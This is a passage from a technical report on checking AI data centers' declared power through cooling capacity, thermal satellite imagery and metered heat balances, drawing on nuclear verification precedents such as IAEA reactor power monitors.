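The maximum heat that cooling equipment can remove depends on the weather. Designers size the equipment for the hottest days, and it can usually remove more heat when the air is cooler. With their fans at full speed, the dry coolers in the previous section's example could remove 2.5 times as much heat on a 5°C day as on a 35°C day. The gain is probably much smaller for air-cooled chillers, whose compressors also limit how much heat they can remove. This is why it mattered that Epoch AI's statement about Colossus 2 covered winter conditions.

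A limit based on a hot-day rating applies only to a load that continues all year. An operator could exceed it during a training run from December to February, when colder air lets the same equipment remove more heat. The operator could also bring in temporary coolers. Epoch AI expects permanent cooling at Colossus 2 to reach about 1.39 GW in early 2027 and thinks mobile coolers could help the site support 1.5 GW of IT power. A checker should calculate the limit for the weather during the period in question and look for rented coolers parked beside the building.

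These one-sided limits work better for checking some declarations than others. In the earlier example, an operator declares 130 MW but diverts 30 MW to a hidden hall. If the declared site has only enough cooling for 100 MW, a count of its cooling equipment reveals the shortfall. The operator can avoid this by building the extra chillers and leaving them idle, which costs little compared with 30 MW of AI chips.

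An operator that declares too little power is harder to catch. If it declares 100 MW and the visible cooling equipment could support 180 MW, spare units, future halls and a conservative design could together explain the surplus. The count of cooling units therefore isn't evidence that the operator lied, but it does justify a request for construction plans or a meter on the coolant loop.

### Below 10 megawatts

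All of this assumes that the checker knows where to look. An operator that diverts power to an undeclared hall needs cooling there as well, and whether anyone notices depends on the hall's size. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that cooling equipment stops distinguishing data centers from ordinary buildings somewhere below 10 MW. They work through three sizes of facility, measured in H100-equivalents, or the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip:

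- **10,000 H100-equivalents** draw about 10 MW. Such a site could fit into about 2,000 square meters and would need an array of cooling towers or a large chiller plant. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do, so the array would look out of place.
- **1,000 H100-equivalents** draw about 1 MW. Manufacturers' standard designs for this size use air-cooled chillers, which also sit outside hospitals, hotels and supermarkets.
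- **100 H100-equivalents** fit in a 12-meter shipping container. Their outdoor condensers look like those of packaged air conditioners, which 43 percent of US commercial buildings have.

A test by the researcher Joshua Clymer gives the threshold some support. In 2025 Clymer published a classifier, a program that labels sites as data centers or not. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. This result fits a threshold anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW, but four buildings are too few to establish one. The result also leaves out the rate of false alarms, which matters a great deal in a search across a whole country. A classifier that wrongly flagged one ordinary building in a thousand would flag thousands of warehouses and hospitals along with a few hidden data centers.

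Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10,000-chip figure relies on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Dry cooling could instead raise the threshold, because their argument for 10 MW depends partly on cooling towers, which many new AI sites don't have. A 10 MW site with air-cooled chillers would have the same type of equipment as a hospital, but more of it. It would need six or seven chillers at the 1.65 MW per chiller implied by the first count at Colossus 2. That many around a 2,000-square-meter building would still be odd, but an analyst would have to compare the cooling with the size of the building, and an operator could defeat that comparison by renting part of a large factory.

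The threshold applies only to finding a site. If an operator declares a 3 MW data center and gives its address, an inspector can count its chillers as easily as those at a larger site. An undeclared 3 MW data center would probably go unnoticed, and much larger ones might too if their operators hid them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 10 to 100 MW, "cannot be ruled out".

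## Can thermal images measure how much heat is leaving?

Cooling equipment warms up when it runs, so a thermal image can show which of a site's chillers and cooling towers are running when a satellite or drone passes over. Calculating the heat output in megawatts from the image is much harder. Researchers have estimated power from images of cooling towers and reactor pipes, but only by also using measurements taken on the ground. Companies have published thermal images of data centers, but apparently they have not published a megawatt figure calculated from one.

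### From infrared light to heat flow

A thermal sensor records radiance, the infrared energy arriving from each patch of ground within a band of wavelengths. Warmer surfaces emit more of it. An analyst has to convert the radiance into a surface temperature and then work out how much heat is leaving.

Calculating a surface's temperature from a thermal image requires its emissivity, which is how strongly it radiates compared with a perfect emitter at the same temperature. Concrete and brick have an emissivity of around 0.9. Bare metal can be far lower, so a shiny duct can look cold when it is hot. The air between the surface and the sensor also absorbs some of the radiation and emits some of its own. *Assessing Yongbyon Reactor Operations Using Landsat Thermal Infrared Satellite Imagery* (Ha, Jeong and Koh, 2024) applied four standard methods of converting radiation to temperature to an image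 from Landsat, the US government's series of earth-observing satellites. The results for the same patch of river differed by up to 3.9°C.

Pixel size is another problem, because the sensor averages everything inside a pixel. Landsat's current thermal pixels are 100 meters across. By the earlier estimate, the dry-cooler fans of a 100 MW site would cover about 2,100 square meters, or a fifth of one pixel. If the fans were 10°C warmer than everything around them, the pixel would look only about 2°C warmer than its neighbors.

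Wind and sun then change the surface temperature itself. Bernstein (2001), in *Monitoring Large Enrichment Plants Using Thermal Imagery from Commercial Satellites*, estimated these effects for the roofs of a huge uranium enrichment plant near Portsmouth, Ohio:

| Influence | Effect on apparent roof temperature |
|---|---|
| Heat from the plant itself | Typically 10–15°C or more; 5–6°C on a hot day |
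| Morning sun | Another 10–15°C |
| Steady wind of 6.7 meters per second | About 15°C lower |
| Emissivity wrong by 5 percent | 2–3°C either way |
| Pixels that mix roof and ground, plus smoothing by the image supplier | About 2°C lower |

Even a perfect temperature map can't measure the heat flow, because the exhaust air carries almost all the heat and emits very little infrared light. Suppose the surfaces inside those 2,100 square meters of fan openings are at 45°C and the surroundings are at 35°C. The openings then radiate about 0.14 MW more than the same area of their surroundings, while the air carries away 100 MW. An image might give the air's temperature rise, but it doesn't show the airflow, and the heat depends on both. If the fans ran at half speed and the temperatures stayed the same, the air would carry away half as much heat, but the image would not change.

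Images from different seasons are also hard to compare. In the earlier dry-cooler example, the same 100 MW load warmed the air by 10°C on a 35°C day and by 25°C on a 5°C day, so the equipment would stand out two and a half times as strongly in the winter image.

### Hot roofs at uranium enrichment plants

Arms control researchers studied thermal images as a check on declarations long before AI data centers existed. They were considering a treaty to end the production of uranium and plutonium for weapons, which would require inspectors to confirm that certain plants had shut down. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using commercial imaging satellites to detect the operation of plutonium-production reactors*, showed from declassified spy satellite photographs that commercial images with one-meter pixels would capture the vapor plumes of large cooling towers. Other researchers had already detected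 warm water from reactors in Landsat images. Zhang and von Hippel found that Landsat satellites could also detect the hot roofs of gaseous diffusion plants, which enrich uranium by pumping it as a gas through hundreds or thousands of stages.

Their companion report, *Using Commercial Observation Satellites to Verify that Uranium Enrichment Gaseous Diffusion Plants*, concluded that satellite images can show whether a large diffusion plant is operating, provided its owner makes no significant effort to conceal it. A yes-or-no finding was enough for a shutdown treaty, but checking a declaration of 130 MW requires a numerical estimate of the heat leaving the site.

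Bernstein's study of the Portsmouth uranium enrichment plant shows how far thermal imaging falls short of measuring heat output, even with an unusually good target. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which takes about ten times as much energy as gas centrifuges for the same output. Each of its three process buildings had a roof of 11 to 13 hectares, and the air under the ceiling was at around 60°C. Bernstein found about 200 Landsat images of the plant from 1988 to 1998. Excluding those that were cloudy, corrupted or had no preview left only 50, or about five a year.

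Bernstein analyzed two thermal images of the plant. In the first, from February 1991, all three buildings were running and their roofs were 11 to 12°C warmer than the scene average. By the second, from March 1994, the operator had shut down 85 to 90 percent of the stages in building 326, but the roofs were 18 to 22°C warmer than the scene average. A checker could tell from either image that the plant was hot.

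But building 326 stood out more from its surroundings after most of its stages had shut down. Its roof was 17.7°C above the scene average in 1994, compared with 11.1°C in 1991, probably because the air was calm on the 1994 date and there was a breeze on the 1991 date. A checker who compared only that building with its background would have concluded that activity had increased.

Comparing a building with its neighbor removes much of the effect of the weather. Building 326 was 0.6°C cooler than building 333 in 1991 and 4.0°C cooler in 1994, which fits the shutdown. Bernstein still judged the result inconclusive because the supplier's smoothing of the image could account for about 2°C of the difference, a change in the emissivity of one roof could account for 2 or 3°C, and the wind may not have cooled the buildings equally. If images at this resolution could not clearly show the near-total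 shutdown of an 11-hectare building, a diversion of 30 MW from a 130 MW site would be far too small to detect.

The roofs also released only part of the plant's heat, because cooling water in each building carried heat to a tower. Bernstein's formula sets the heat passing through a roof equal to the heat the roof loses to the air and sky. For a 60°C interior, 4°C air and a roof 10 centimeters thick, it gives a roof temperature of 18°C and a heat flow of about 210 watts per square meter, or roughly 80 MW over all three roofs. On a 35°C day, the roofs would release less than half as much heat at the same interior temperature.

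Data center roofs would be worse evidence. By Bernstein's formula, on a 4°C night a computer hall at 30°C would warm its roof to about 7°C above the outdoor air, while an office at 22°C would warm the same roof to about 5°C above it. On a 30°C night, the hall's roof would not stand out. A checker would do better to look at the cooling equipment.

Bernstein concluded that thermal images could not be used alone. At a few hundred dollars per image, they might still prompt an inspection, help inspectors prepare for one, or let them visit less often. That seems fair for data centers too, although modern satellites have removed the problem of pixel size.

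### Cooling towers with a known heat load

American national laboratories have tried for decades to estimate a plant's power from its cooling towers. In *Cooling tower and plume modeling for satellite remote sensing applications*, Powers (1995) found that the apparent temperature of the plume of condensed water above a tower depends on how much liquid water the plume holds, the size of the droplets and the infrared band. Two plumes from equal heat loads can therefore look different.

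Researchers at the Savannah River Site, a US nuclear complex in South Carolina, then tested plume models at a nuclear power plant with two very large cooling towers. *Plant Vogtle cooling tower studies* (2000) reports six sets of field measurements. The infrared images clearly showed the plume temperature changing as one reactor shut down. The calculated temperatures agreed well with the measured ones for large plumes but were several degrees too low for small ones. Plume volumes estimated from video were typically 20 to 30 percent larger than the simulated volumes, and one was twice as large.

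The Department of Energy also built a satellite partly for this purpose, the Multispectral Thermal Imager, with thermal pixels 20 meters across. Garrett's *Monitoring Waste Heat Rejection to the Environment via Remote Sensing* reports that the satellite photographed the cooling systems of five nuclear plants over about two years and produced 10 to 33 high-quality images. The team needed computer simulations of the water and air to interpret the images. Garrett also says that continuous thermal imaging of a plant is not feasible from aircraft or satellites.

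Fan-driven towers, the kind data centers use, pose a different problem because their exhaust is often just warm, humid air. As Carl Salvaggio of the Rochester Institute of Technology says in *Remote technology sees through ice, snow and hot air* (2008), "you can't see hot air". Salvaggio's group instead used the temperatures of the fan blades, motors and supports. These surfaces exchange radiation with one another inside the tower, and the plume partly blocks the view. Montanaro simulated these effects in *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers* (2009) to produce a table of temperature corrections. In a related paper, Montanaro and colleagues put the corrections at about 1 to 9°C.

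Savannah River built the corrections into a computer program, which Aleman and Garrett (2015) describe in *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)*. The program starts with a guess at the temperature of the hot water entering the tower. It uses the weather and the flows of air and water to calculate how warm the exhaust air and visible surfaces should be. It then compares these temperatures with the image and adjusts the guess until they match. The heat released follows from how much the water cools in the tower.

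The estimate also becomes much more uncertain when the sensor is more than about 45° from vertical. At that angle, the fan housing typically hides the whole opening, so the program must rely on the roof deck and the outside of the housing.

Two other projects at sites with a known heat load used cameras on the ground. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning to Predict the Energy Discharge Levels* (Sobecki, Deschaine and d'Entremont, 2024) studied a 12-cell cooling tower at a gas-fired power plant that releases 400 to 700 MW of heat. Eight ordinary cameras photographed the visible plume, and a model estimated the heat from the plume's volume and the weather. *Reactor Power Level Estimation by Fusing Multi-Modal Sensor Measurements* (Rao, Greulich and colleagues, 2020) used small infrared cameras pointed at the coolant pipes, pumps and fans outside an 85 MW research reactor at Oak Ridge National Laboratory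 in Tennessee, and trained software on readings at known power levels.

| Test | Input to the estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Aleman and Garrett, fans on | Measured water temperature, weather, flows | 24–26% of the average drop in water temperature |
| Aleman and Garrett, fans off | Measured water temperature, weather, water flow | 65–89% of the average drop |
| Sobecki and colleagues | Plume volume and weather | About 5% on average; up to 118% in single cases |
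| Rao and colleagues | Infrared temperature difference between two pipes | 5.1% |

If the water flow is known, heat is proportional to the drop in water temperature, so the Savannah River program's errors apply to heat as well. Those errors are typical of single readings, and averages were more accurate. With the fans on, one tower cooled its water by an average of 3.18°C and the program calculated 3.17°C, although at another tower its average was 16 percent too low. But these tests started from water temperatures that sensors had measured in the tower. An estimate from a thermal image would add the image's errors, and an uncorrected error of several degrees would be larger than the temperature drop itself.

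The same measurements show that a tower's warmth can be a poor guide to the heat it removes, since the second tower's exhaust was warmer when the tower was taking less heat out of each liter of water. With the fans on, the air came out an average of 1.2°C cooler than it went in, because evaporation carried the heat away. With the fans off, the air came out 7.3°C warmer than it went in, but the tower cooled its water by only 1.3°C, compared with 3.6°C when the fans were on. The fans-off readings came from colder months, which probably explains some of the contrast.

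The 5 percent average error that Sobecki and colleagues report makes their model look more accurate than it was, because high and low errors canceled out over the 289 cases. Guessing 550 MW every time would have produced a worst error of 38 percent, a third of the model's. Adding a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples, brought the individual estimates close to the true values, but its inputs included data from the plant, and it had been trained on known power levels at that same tower.

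Rao and colleagues came closest to a usable meter. Adding acoustic and electrical sensors to the infrared cameras reduced the error to about 3.5 percent. They tested the software on readings from the same few hours as its training data, so the error might grow over a full year of weather. A checker would also need to know the true power for some period, and an operator who agreed to that could presumably also allow a meter on the pipe.

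### Reactors at Yongbyon

North Korea's nuclear center at Yongbyon is a more realistic case, because outside analysts can't install cameras there or ask for the water flow. It has a small reactor that makes plutonium and a newer light water reactor. *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea's Yongbyon Site* (Burkhard and Bridges, 2025) lists the newer reactor's nominal thermal power as 100 MW, about the heat a 100 MW data center gives off. Both reactors discharge cooling water into a river.

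Ha and colleagues tried to measure how much the water warmed at the newer reactor by comparing river temperatures at the intake and the outflow in five Landsat images from April and May of 2022 to 2024. On the two days when other images showed water flowing out, the outflow was 2.2 to 2.8°C warmer than the intake. On the other three days, it was 0.5 to 1.4°C warmer. The outflow was warmer in all five images, as expected, but their best method is accurate to about 1.1°C at each point, so the difference could be wrong by as much as 2.2°C.

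A more accurate temperature still wouldn't give the reactor's power without the flow. A discharge warmed by 2.5°C could be carrying 25 MW at a flow of 2.4 cubic meters per second, or 100 MW at 9.6. 38 North's *North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Facility* (2017) describes an image of the older reactor, whose discharge had melted a channel through the river ice. The analysts at 38 North, a website that follows North Korea, inferred that the reactor was very likely running, but considered it impossible to estimate its power without the temperature rise or the flow.

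According to *Remote sensing of power station thermal discharges*, a typical coastal power station generating 1,000 MW of electricity might take in 50 cubic meters of seawater a second and return it about 10°C warmer. That flow and temperature rise imply about 2,100 MW of waste heat. The flow can't be measured from a thermal image, but an operator or inspector could supply it.

The best record of how often Landsat detects a running reactor is *Enhancing Understanding of Yongbyon Through Thermal Imagery*, from Beyond Parallel, a project of the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The study compared 29 images from January 2022 to March 2024 with other reports of when the reactors ran. It lists eight months with a strong signal over one or both reactors or in the river. In seven other months there was only a weak signal although at least one reactor was running, and in February 2023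 there was none.

The analysts never found a strong signal when the reactors were off, and they suggest that a strong signal is good evidence of operation. That seems reasonable, but they describe only about three interruptions. They also dismissed a warm patch in the river in January 2022 as sand and rock that the sun had probably heated. Someone less familiar with the site could have mistaken the patch for a discharge.

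Sharper images made it easier to locate the heat but did not provide a power figure. SatVu's *Use case* (2024) describes a series from HotSat-1, the British thermal imaging company's first satellite. Heat was limited on October 28, 2023, hard to distinguish in haze on November 17, and clear over both reactors on November 23. 38 North's *North Korea's Pursuit of an ELWR* (2024) combines evidence of warm discharge with heat at the electrical switchyard, but even with several images it suggests only a broad stage of operation for the newer reactor, either testing or early operation.

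### Data centers from orbit and from the air

Commercial thermal images are now much sharper than Landsat's. SatVu's current satellite, HotSat-2, has pixels 3.5 meters across, according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026). Each pixel covers about 12 square meters, so one of the large fans at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would span between two and three pixels. Bernstein considered ten pixels a rough minimum for detecting an operating plant, and ten HotSat-2 pixels cover only about 120 square meters.

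HotSat-2 measures mid-wave infrared, at about 3.7 to 5 micrometers, whereas Landsat uses longer waves. Sunlight contains more of the shorter waves, so a daytime image may include reflected sunlight as well as heat. HotSat-2 can avoid this by taking images at night.

In December 2025 SatVu released an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, that shows activity at cooling systems and substations. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that SatVu did not name the facility but that Rockdale is home to a Riot Platforms mine that uses 700 MW. That figure is the mine's known consumption and was not calculated from the image.

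SatVu mostly presents its images as evidence of when and where equipment runs. Its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* says they can reveal a delayed opening or a campus where only one building draws power. The company also told DataCentreNews UK that close views can show which substations and cooling systems are under load. These uses are plausible and valuable to a checker. SatVu's claim that its monitoring works regardless of weather is harder to accept, given the haze at Yongbyon.

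A SatVu executive has said that thermal images can confirm "at what intensity" a site is running, according to ISS Tracker's *SatVu zooms in on energy facilities in Cuba, India and Australia* (2026). Intensity could mean a ranking of equipment by brightness, which an image can supply. To support a figure in megawatts, SatVu would need to compare images with metered load at several sites and in different weather. No one, including SatVu, seems to have published such a comparison for data centers.

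Drones can get closer, and their operators can choose the time and angle. The drone survey described earlier was useful because its result was so clear: a 50 MW building's rooftop cooling was entirely cold. A drone might also supply the kind of image that the Savannah River program needs. Aleman and Garrett's sample settings are for an infrared camera at 350 feet (107 meters), where each pixel covers 13 centimeters. A checker who also had the water flow and local weather could try the method on a data center's cooling towers. It would be optimistic to assume an error of around 25 percent per reading, since that was the error before any image was used. Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers would need a different model.

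A thermal image is most useful at such sites when combined with a count of the equipment. In the earlier example, 60 air-cooled chillers can each remove 2 MW, or 120 MW in total. If a night image shows 20 of them cold, the other 40 can be removing at most about 80 MW, or somewhat more if the air is cool. An operator who reported 110 MW of IT power for that hour would have to explain the difference. But 60 warm chillers would not confirm the 110 MW, because operators often run every unit at part load, and each might be removing 0.5 MW or 2 MW.

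## How accurate is a heat balance metered inside the facility?

A heat meter on a coolant loop measures the coolant's temperatures and its flow, which a thermal image can't show. A good meter can measure the heat in a pipe to within a few percent, more accurately than any method that works from outside the site. But published heat balances for computers and small reactors have often been off by 10 percent or more, because some heat left by another route or the instruments were poor.

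### The heat-meter equation and its errors

A heat meter consists of a flow sensor, two temperature sensors and a small calculator. One temperature sensor sits in the pipe that takes cool liquid to the servers, and the other in the pipe that brings warm liquid back. The calculator works out

heat = density × flow × specific heat × temperature difference,

where the specific heat is the energy needed to warm one kilogram of the liquid by one degree. Engineers usually give the difference in kelvins (K), which are the same size as degrees Celsius.

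A cubic meter of warm water absorbs about 4.15 megajoules for each kelvin it warms. Removing 100 MW of heat with water that warms by 10 K therefore takes 100 / (4.15 × 10), or about 2.4 cubic meters of water a second. At a speed of 2 meters per second, that flow would fill a pipe 1.2 meters across. A large site would normally divide it among several smaller pipes, each of which needs a meter.

An error of 1 percent in the flow causes an error of 1 percent in the heat. The temperature sensors cause more trouble, because the meter subtracts one reading from the other. Suppose each sensor is good to 0.1 K and their errors are independent. The difference is then uncertain by 0.1 × √2, or 0.14 K, which is 1.4 percent of 10 K. With a flow meter good to 1 percent, the total is

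√(1.4² + 1.0²) = 1.7 percent.

If the difference is only 5 K, the temperature part doubles to 2.8 percent and the total rises to 3.0 percent.

Manufacturers reduce this error by selling temperature sensors in matched pairs. If both sensors read 0.3 K too high, the difference between them is still correct. An inspector can test a pair by putting both sensors in the same water bath.

The operator controls the temperature difference by choosing how fast to pump. Jadhav and Liu report that the pumps at the Frontier supercomputer moved about 200 kilograms of water a second in winter and 350 to 400 in summer. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) gives Frontier's average waste heat as around 9 MW. At that load, the water would warm by about 11 K in winter but by less than 6 K in summer, and the sensors in the example above would be accurate to 1.7 percent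 in winter and 2.7 percent in summer. Jadhav and Liu also found that Frontier normally pumps 2.9 times as much water as it needs to stay thermally safe. Slower pumping would save electricity and make the heat measurement more precise.

### Accuracy classes and field results

The European standard EN 1434 divides heat meters into three accuracy classes and limits the error of each part. At the rated flow, the limit for the flow sensor is about 1 percent in class 1, 2 percent in class 2 and 3 percent in class 3. The limit is 0.5 + 3*m*/*D* percent for the pair of temperature sensors and 0.5 + *m*/*D* percent for the calculator, where *D* is the temperature difference and *m* is the smallest difference the meter is approved to measure, often 3 K. The standard adds the three limits together.

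| Temperature difference | Example above | Class 1 limit | Class 2 limit | Class 3 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 K | 3.0% | 4.4% | 5.4% | 6.4% |
| 10 K | 1.7% | 3.2% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 20 K | 1.2% | 2.6% | 3.6% | 4.6% |

The limits are wider than the errors in the example partly because adding them assumes that every part is wrong by the maximum amount in the same direction. Most new meters should have smaller errors than this worst case.

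Ofgem, the British energy regulator, distinguishes the type-approval tests in part 4 of EN 1434 from the verification tests in part 5, which apply to the individual meter on site. An inspector would want both, because a certificate for a meter model does not prove that a particular meter is accurate.

Installation can matter more than the meter's class. In *Heat meter accuracy testing*, a study for the UK government, Butler, Abela and Martin (2016) tested 12 new meters, all sold as class 2, and six used ones, deliberately installing some of them badly. Flow readings generally stayed accurate, with an average error of 2.74 percent for the smaller meters at rated flow. The main exception was air in the pipe, which stopped the ultrasonic meters from registering anything.

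Temperature sensors were more sensitive to installation. Those inside the pipe, or in pockets that reach into it, gave an average energy error of 3 percent. Sensors strapped to the outside gave 9 percent, and the error reached 60 percent when the testers mounted the two sensors of a pair differently. This is a problem for an inspector, because strapping sensors to the outside is the obvious way to measure without asking the operator to drain the pipe.

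Butler and colleagues then combined their results with audit records of how often each fault occurs in practice. They estimated with 95 percent confidence that metering across the UK's renewable heat program was between 5.9 percent too low and 2.8 percent too high. The energy-monitoring project OpenEnergyMonitor reported slightly better results, from only a few tests, in a forum thread also called *Heat meter accuracy testing*. Its meters read 1.67 percent low on average and 3.24 percent low at worst.

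In both sets of results, the meters tended to read low, which would make an undeclared load harder to notice. The meters were also small. Butler and colleagues tested models for pipes 25 and 40 millimeters across, and a 25-millimeter pipe carries only about a liter a second. The physics is the same in a data center's pipes, but a meter for a half-meter pipe is much harder to send to a laboratory for recalibration.

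### How much of the electricity turns up in the water?

Even a perfect meter measures only the heat in its own pipe. At the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany, the warm-water loop removed heat equal to only about 90 percent of the electricity that a fully liquid-cooled cluster used. The gap is surprising because *From Facility to Application Sensor Data* describes racks without fans, which the center could insulate so that almost no heat would escape into the room.

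The gap did not widen as the water got warmer, which the Leibniz team took as a sign that the insulation worked, because a heat leak through the rack walls should have grown with the water temperature. The missing heat is still unexplained. A flow meter that read 10 percent low would produce the same steady gap, and so would a power measurement that included equipment outside the cooling loop. A checker who had only these figures could not tell whether the cause was a faulty meter or a second cooling circuit.

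An inspector can still use a steady gap to notice changes. If the inspector had established that a loop normally carries away heat equal to 90 percent of the electricity used, a fall to 80 percent would need an explanation, even if nobody knew where the original missing 10 percent went.

The iDataCool cluster at the University of Regensburg, also in Germany, had a more obvious gap. *iDataCool* (Meyer, Ries and colleagues, 2013) describes 216 computing nodes cooled with water at up to 70°C. Air still cooled the power supplies and network switches, so their heat never entered the water. Some heat also escaped from the hot pipes. As the water got hotter, a larger share of the heat escaped to the air, so the temperature difference shrank at a constant flow, even though the nodes used about 7 percent more power at 70°C than at 49°C.

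At iDataCool, the flow meter on the rack circuit was accurate to 1 percent, but those on the other circuits were accurate only to about 10 percent. The main temperature sensors were accurate to 0.2 K and measured a difference of about 5 K. The resulting error in the measured heat is about 5.7 percent on the rack circuit, nearly all of it from the temperature sensors. On a circuit with one of the less accurate flow meters and the same temperature difference, the error is about 11.5 percent.

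Frontier has the best recent data. Its records include simultaneous measurements of the flow and temperature in each loop, the total waste heat and the computers' power use. *Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* calls computing power and waste heat "tightly coupled" and reports rare heat peaks above 25 MW. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how closely the two figures agree, because a meter that always read 10 percent low would also track the load.

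Missing and rejected readings also affect accuracy. Jadhav and Liu used 47,186 ten-minute records from 2023, about 90 percent of the number in a full year. They removed sensor faults, maintenance shutdowns and impossible readings, such as water that returned colder than it went out. They also removed heat loads above 15 MW. Frontier's waste heat can reach 28 MW, so this limit may apply to a single branch of the loop. Such filtering is reasonable for building a model of the cooling system, but a checker would have to be much more careful about discarding high readings, because an undeclared load could look like a sensor fault.

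A heat balance can also miss heat from power conversion. Frontier's racks contain rectifiers, which turn alternating current into direct current. *A Digital Twin Framework for Liquid-cooled Supercomputers as Demonstrated at Exascale* (Brewer, Wojda and colleagues, 2024) gives the rectifiers an efficiency of 96 percent and puts the average loss from the rectifiers and the next stage of converters at 1.1 MW. If a site kept similar rectifiers in a separate, air-cooled room, 4 percent of the servers' electricity would turn into heat before it reached the liquid-cooled racks.

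No operator of a commercial AI data center appears to have published a comparable balance. The supercomputers are a good guide to the physics, but they are unusually well instrumented, and their operators had no reason to mislead anyone.

### Coolant mixtures

The heat-meter equation requires the density and specific heat of the liquid actually in the loop. Many loops contain glycol, an antifreeze. A liter of half glycol and half water absorbs roughly 13 percent less heat per degree than a liter of plain water, so a meter set for water would read about 15 percent too high, which is several times the sensor error in the earlier example.

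This mistake is common enough that official guidance addresses it. SEAI's *Heat Meter Commissioning Report* (2021), a checklist from Ireland's energy agency, has questions about what liquid the system contains and whether the installer has set the meter for it. DECC, then the UK's energy department, published a note on measurement bias that includes corrections for two kinds of glycol at different levels of frost protection.

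Frontier's records contain a smaller version of the problem. The loop that runs through the computer cabinets holds a 50 percent glycol solution, but Jadhav and Liu note that the original dataset does not specify whether that is by mass or by volume. The choice changes the calculated heat by roughly 1 percent. The next loop holds pure water, so a checker could avoid the question by metering that loop instead.

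An operator could also exploit the setting. If an inspector set a meter for a half-and-half mixture and the operator later replaced the coolant with plain water, the meter would read about 13 percent too low, even with its seals intact and every sensor working properly. An inspector would need to sample the liquid at each visit or measure its density continuously.

### Tanks, pipes and time lags

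Many cooling systems include a tank of water that evens out the temperature or keeps the servers cool during a power failure. If the tank warms up or cools down between two readings, the average error in the balance is the change in stored heat divided by the time between them.

The 1,000-cubic-meter tank in the first section's example absorbs 5.8 MWh as it warms by 5 K. At a 100 MW site, that stored heat would distort the balance by 5.8 percent over an hour, 0.24 percent over a day and 0.03 percent over a week. The 800-liter buffer tank at iDataCool could absorb only a few minutes of the cluster's heat for the same temperature rise.

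An operator could use a much larger tank to disguise when a load ran, but could not hide the load for long. A tank of 10,000 cubic meters that warms by 10 K stores about 115 MWh, enough to absorb the heat from a 10 MW hall for half a day. The tank would then have to cool down, and the stored heat would pass through the meter. Placing a meter between the servers and the tank would avoid this problem.

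Pipes cause shorter delays. A graphics processor in Frontier draws 88 watts when idle and up to 560 watts at full load, and it can switch between the two almost instantly. The meter can't detect the change until the warmer water reaches it, which takes over four minutes if the meter is 500 meters away and the water moves at 2 meters per second.

Suppose a site's load jumps from 50 to 100 MW and the heat reaches the meter five minutes later. In the first ten minutes, the electrical load averages 100 MW but the metered heat averages 75 MW. Over a day, the same delay causes an error of less than 0.2 percent. A change in the temperature of the supply water has a similar effect, because the water returning at any moment left several minutes earlier. A checker should therefore compare daily or weekly totals, and use shorter intervals mainly to see whether heat and electricity rise and fall in the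 same pattern.

### The reactor power monitor

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already uses a heat balance to check the declared power of research reactors. Its advanced thermohydraulic power monitor measures the temperature and flow of the water in the reactor's primary cooling loop, which takes heat directly from the core. The monitor then calculates the current heat output and the total energy produced, according to the IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011).

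The total energy matters because it limits how much plutonium the reactor could have made. A reactor that burns natural uranium makes roughly one gram of plutonium for each megawatt-day of heat. A 25 MW reactor running all year would therefore make about 9 kilograms, slightly more than the 8 kilograms that the IAEA considers enough for a nuclear weapon.

Curtis, Schanfein and colleagues (2013) report in *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* that the IAEA generally uses the monitor only at reactors above that size. They explain that heat is convenient to measure because operators of research reactors often rearrange the core, which changes the radiation around it. The heat balance works the same way in any arrangement. A data center has a similar advantage, since replacing one kind of chip with another does not change the relationship between electricity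 and heat.

Reid, Budlong-Sylvester and Anzelon (2016), in *Strengthening IAEA Safeguards for Research Reactors*, describe the temperature sensors and acoustic flow meters as independent IAEA equipment, so the inspectors don't rely on the operator's instruments. The IAEA seals the monitor's cabinet so that inspectors can tell whether anyone has opened it. According to the IAEA's handbook, seals can also protect the signals that unattended monitors send, and the agency runs such systems at headquarters for at least 90 days before installing them, to catch early failures.

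If the energy the monitor measures matches the declaration, inspectors have confirmed that the reactor ran as its operator reported. If it's higher, the reactor may have produced substantial amounts of undeclared plutonium. Reid and colleagues note that many reactors can safely run above their official power rating, or for more hours a week than the operator declares, and a continuous record of heat would reveal either. According to the IAEA's *Verifying the Research*, the monitor can work remotely, and inspectors can base the number of visits on how much plutonium the reactor is making.

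This is a close precedent, but the IAEA has not used it widely. Reid and colleagues wrote in 2016 that only a limited number of high-power research reactors had such a system, and they recommended considering it for smaller ones. Curtis and colleagues considered using process monitoring, which includes this kind of equipment, more widely at three types of facility, including reactors below 25 MW. They concluded that developing, installing and maintaining it would probably cost too much. That may not be true of AI sites, where a few heat meters would cost very little compared with the chips.

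The monitor also needs a pipe carrying pumped water. Many small reactors sit in open pools and rely on natural circulation, so they have no suitable place to measure the flow. A data center cooled directly by outdoor air has the same problem.

The most important difference between a reactor and a data center is how easily an operator could avoid the meter. The heat of a large reactor core has to leave through the primary loop, or the fuel will overheat, so an IAEA inspector needs to meter one large circuit. A data center has many separate heat sources, and an operator can give any hall its own loop, so an inspector must first be sure of having found every loop.

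### What reactor calibrations show about accuracy

Operators of small reactors use the same heat balance to calibrate their own instruments, and their results are a useful warning. Hassan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Thermal Power in the 3 MW TRIGA MARK II*, ran a research reactor in Bangladesh at three power levels and measured the heat in its cooling loop:

| Power shown by the reactor's instruments | Heat found by the balance | Shortfall |
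|---|---|---|
| 1,000 kW | 831.5 kW | 17% |
| 1,500 kW | 1,293.5 kW | 14% |
| 2,000 kW | 1,755.4 kW | 12% |

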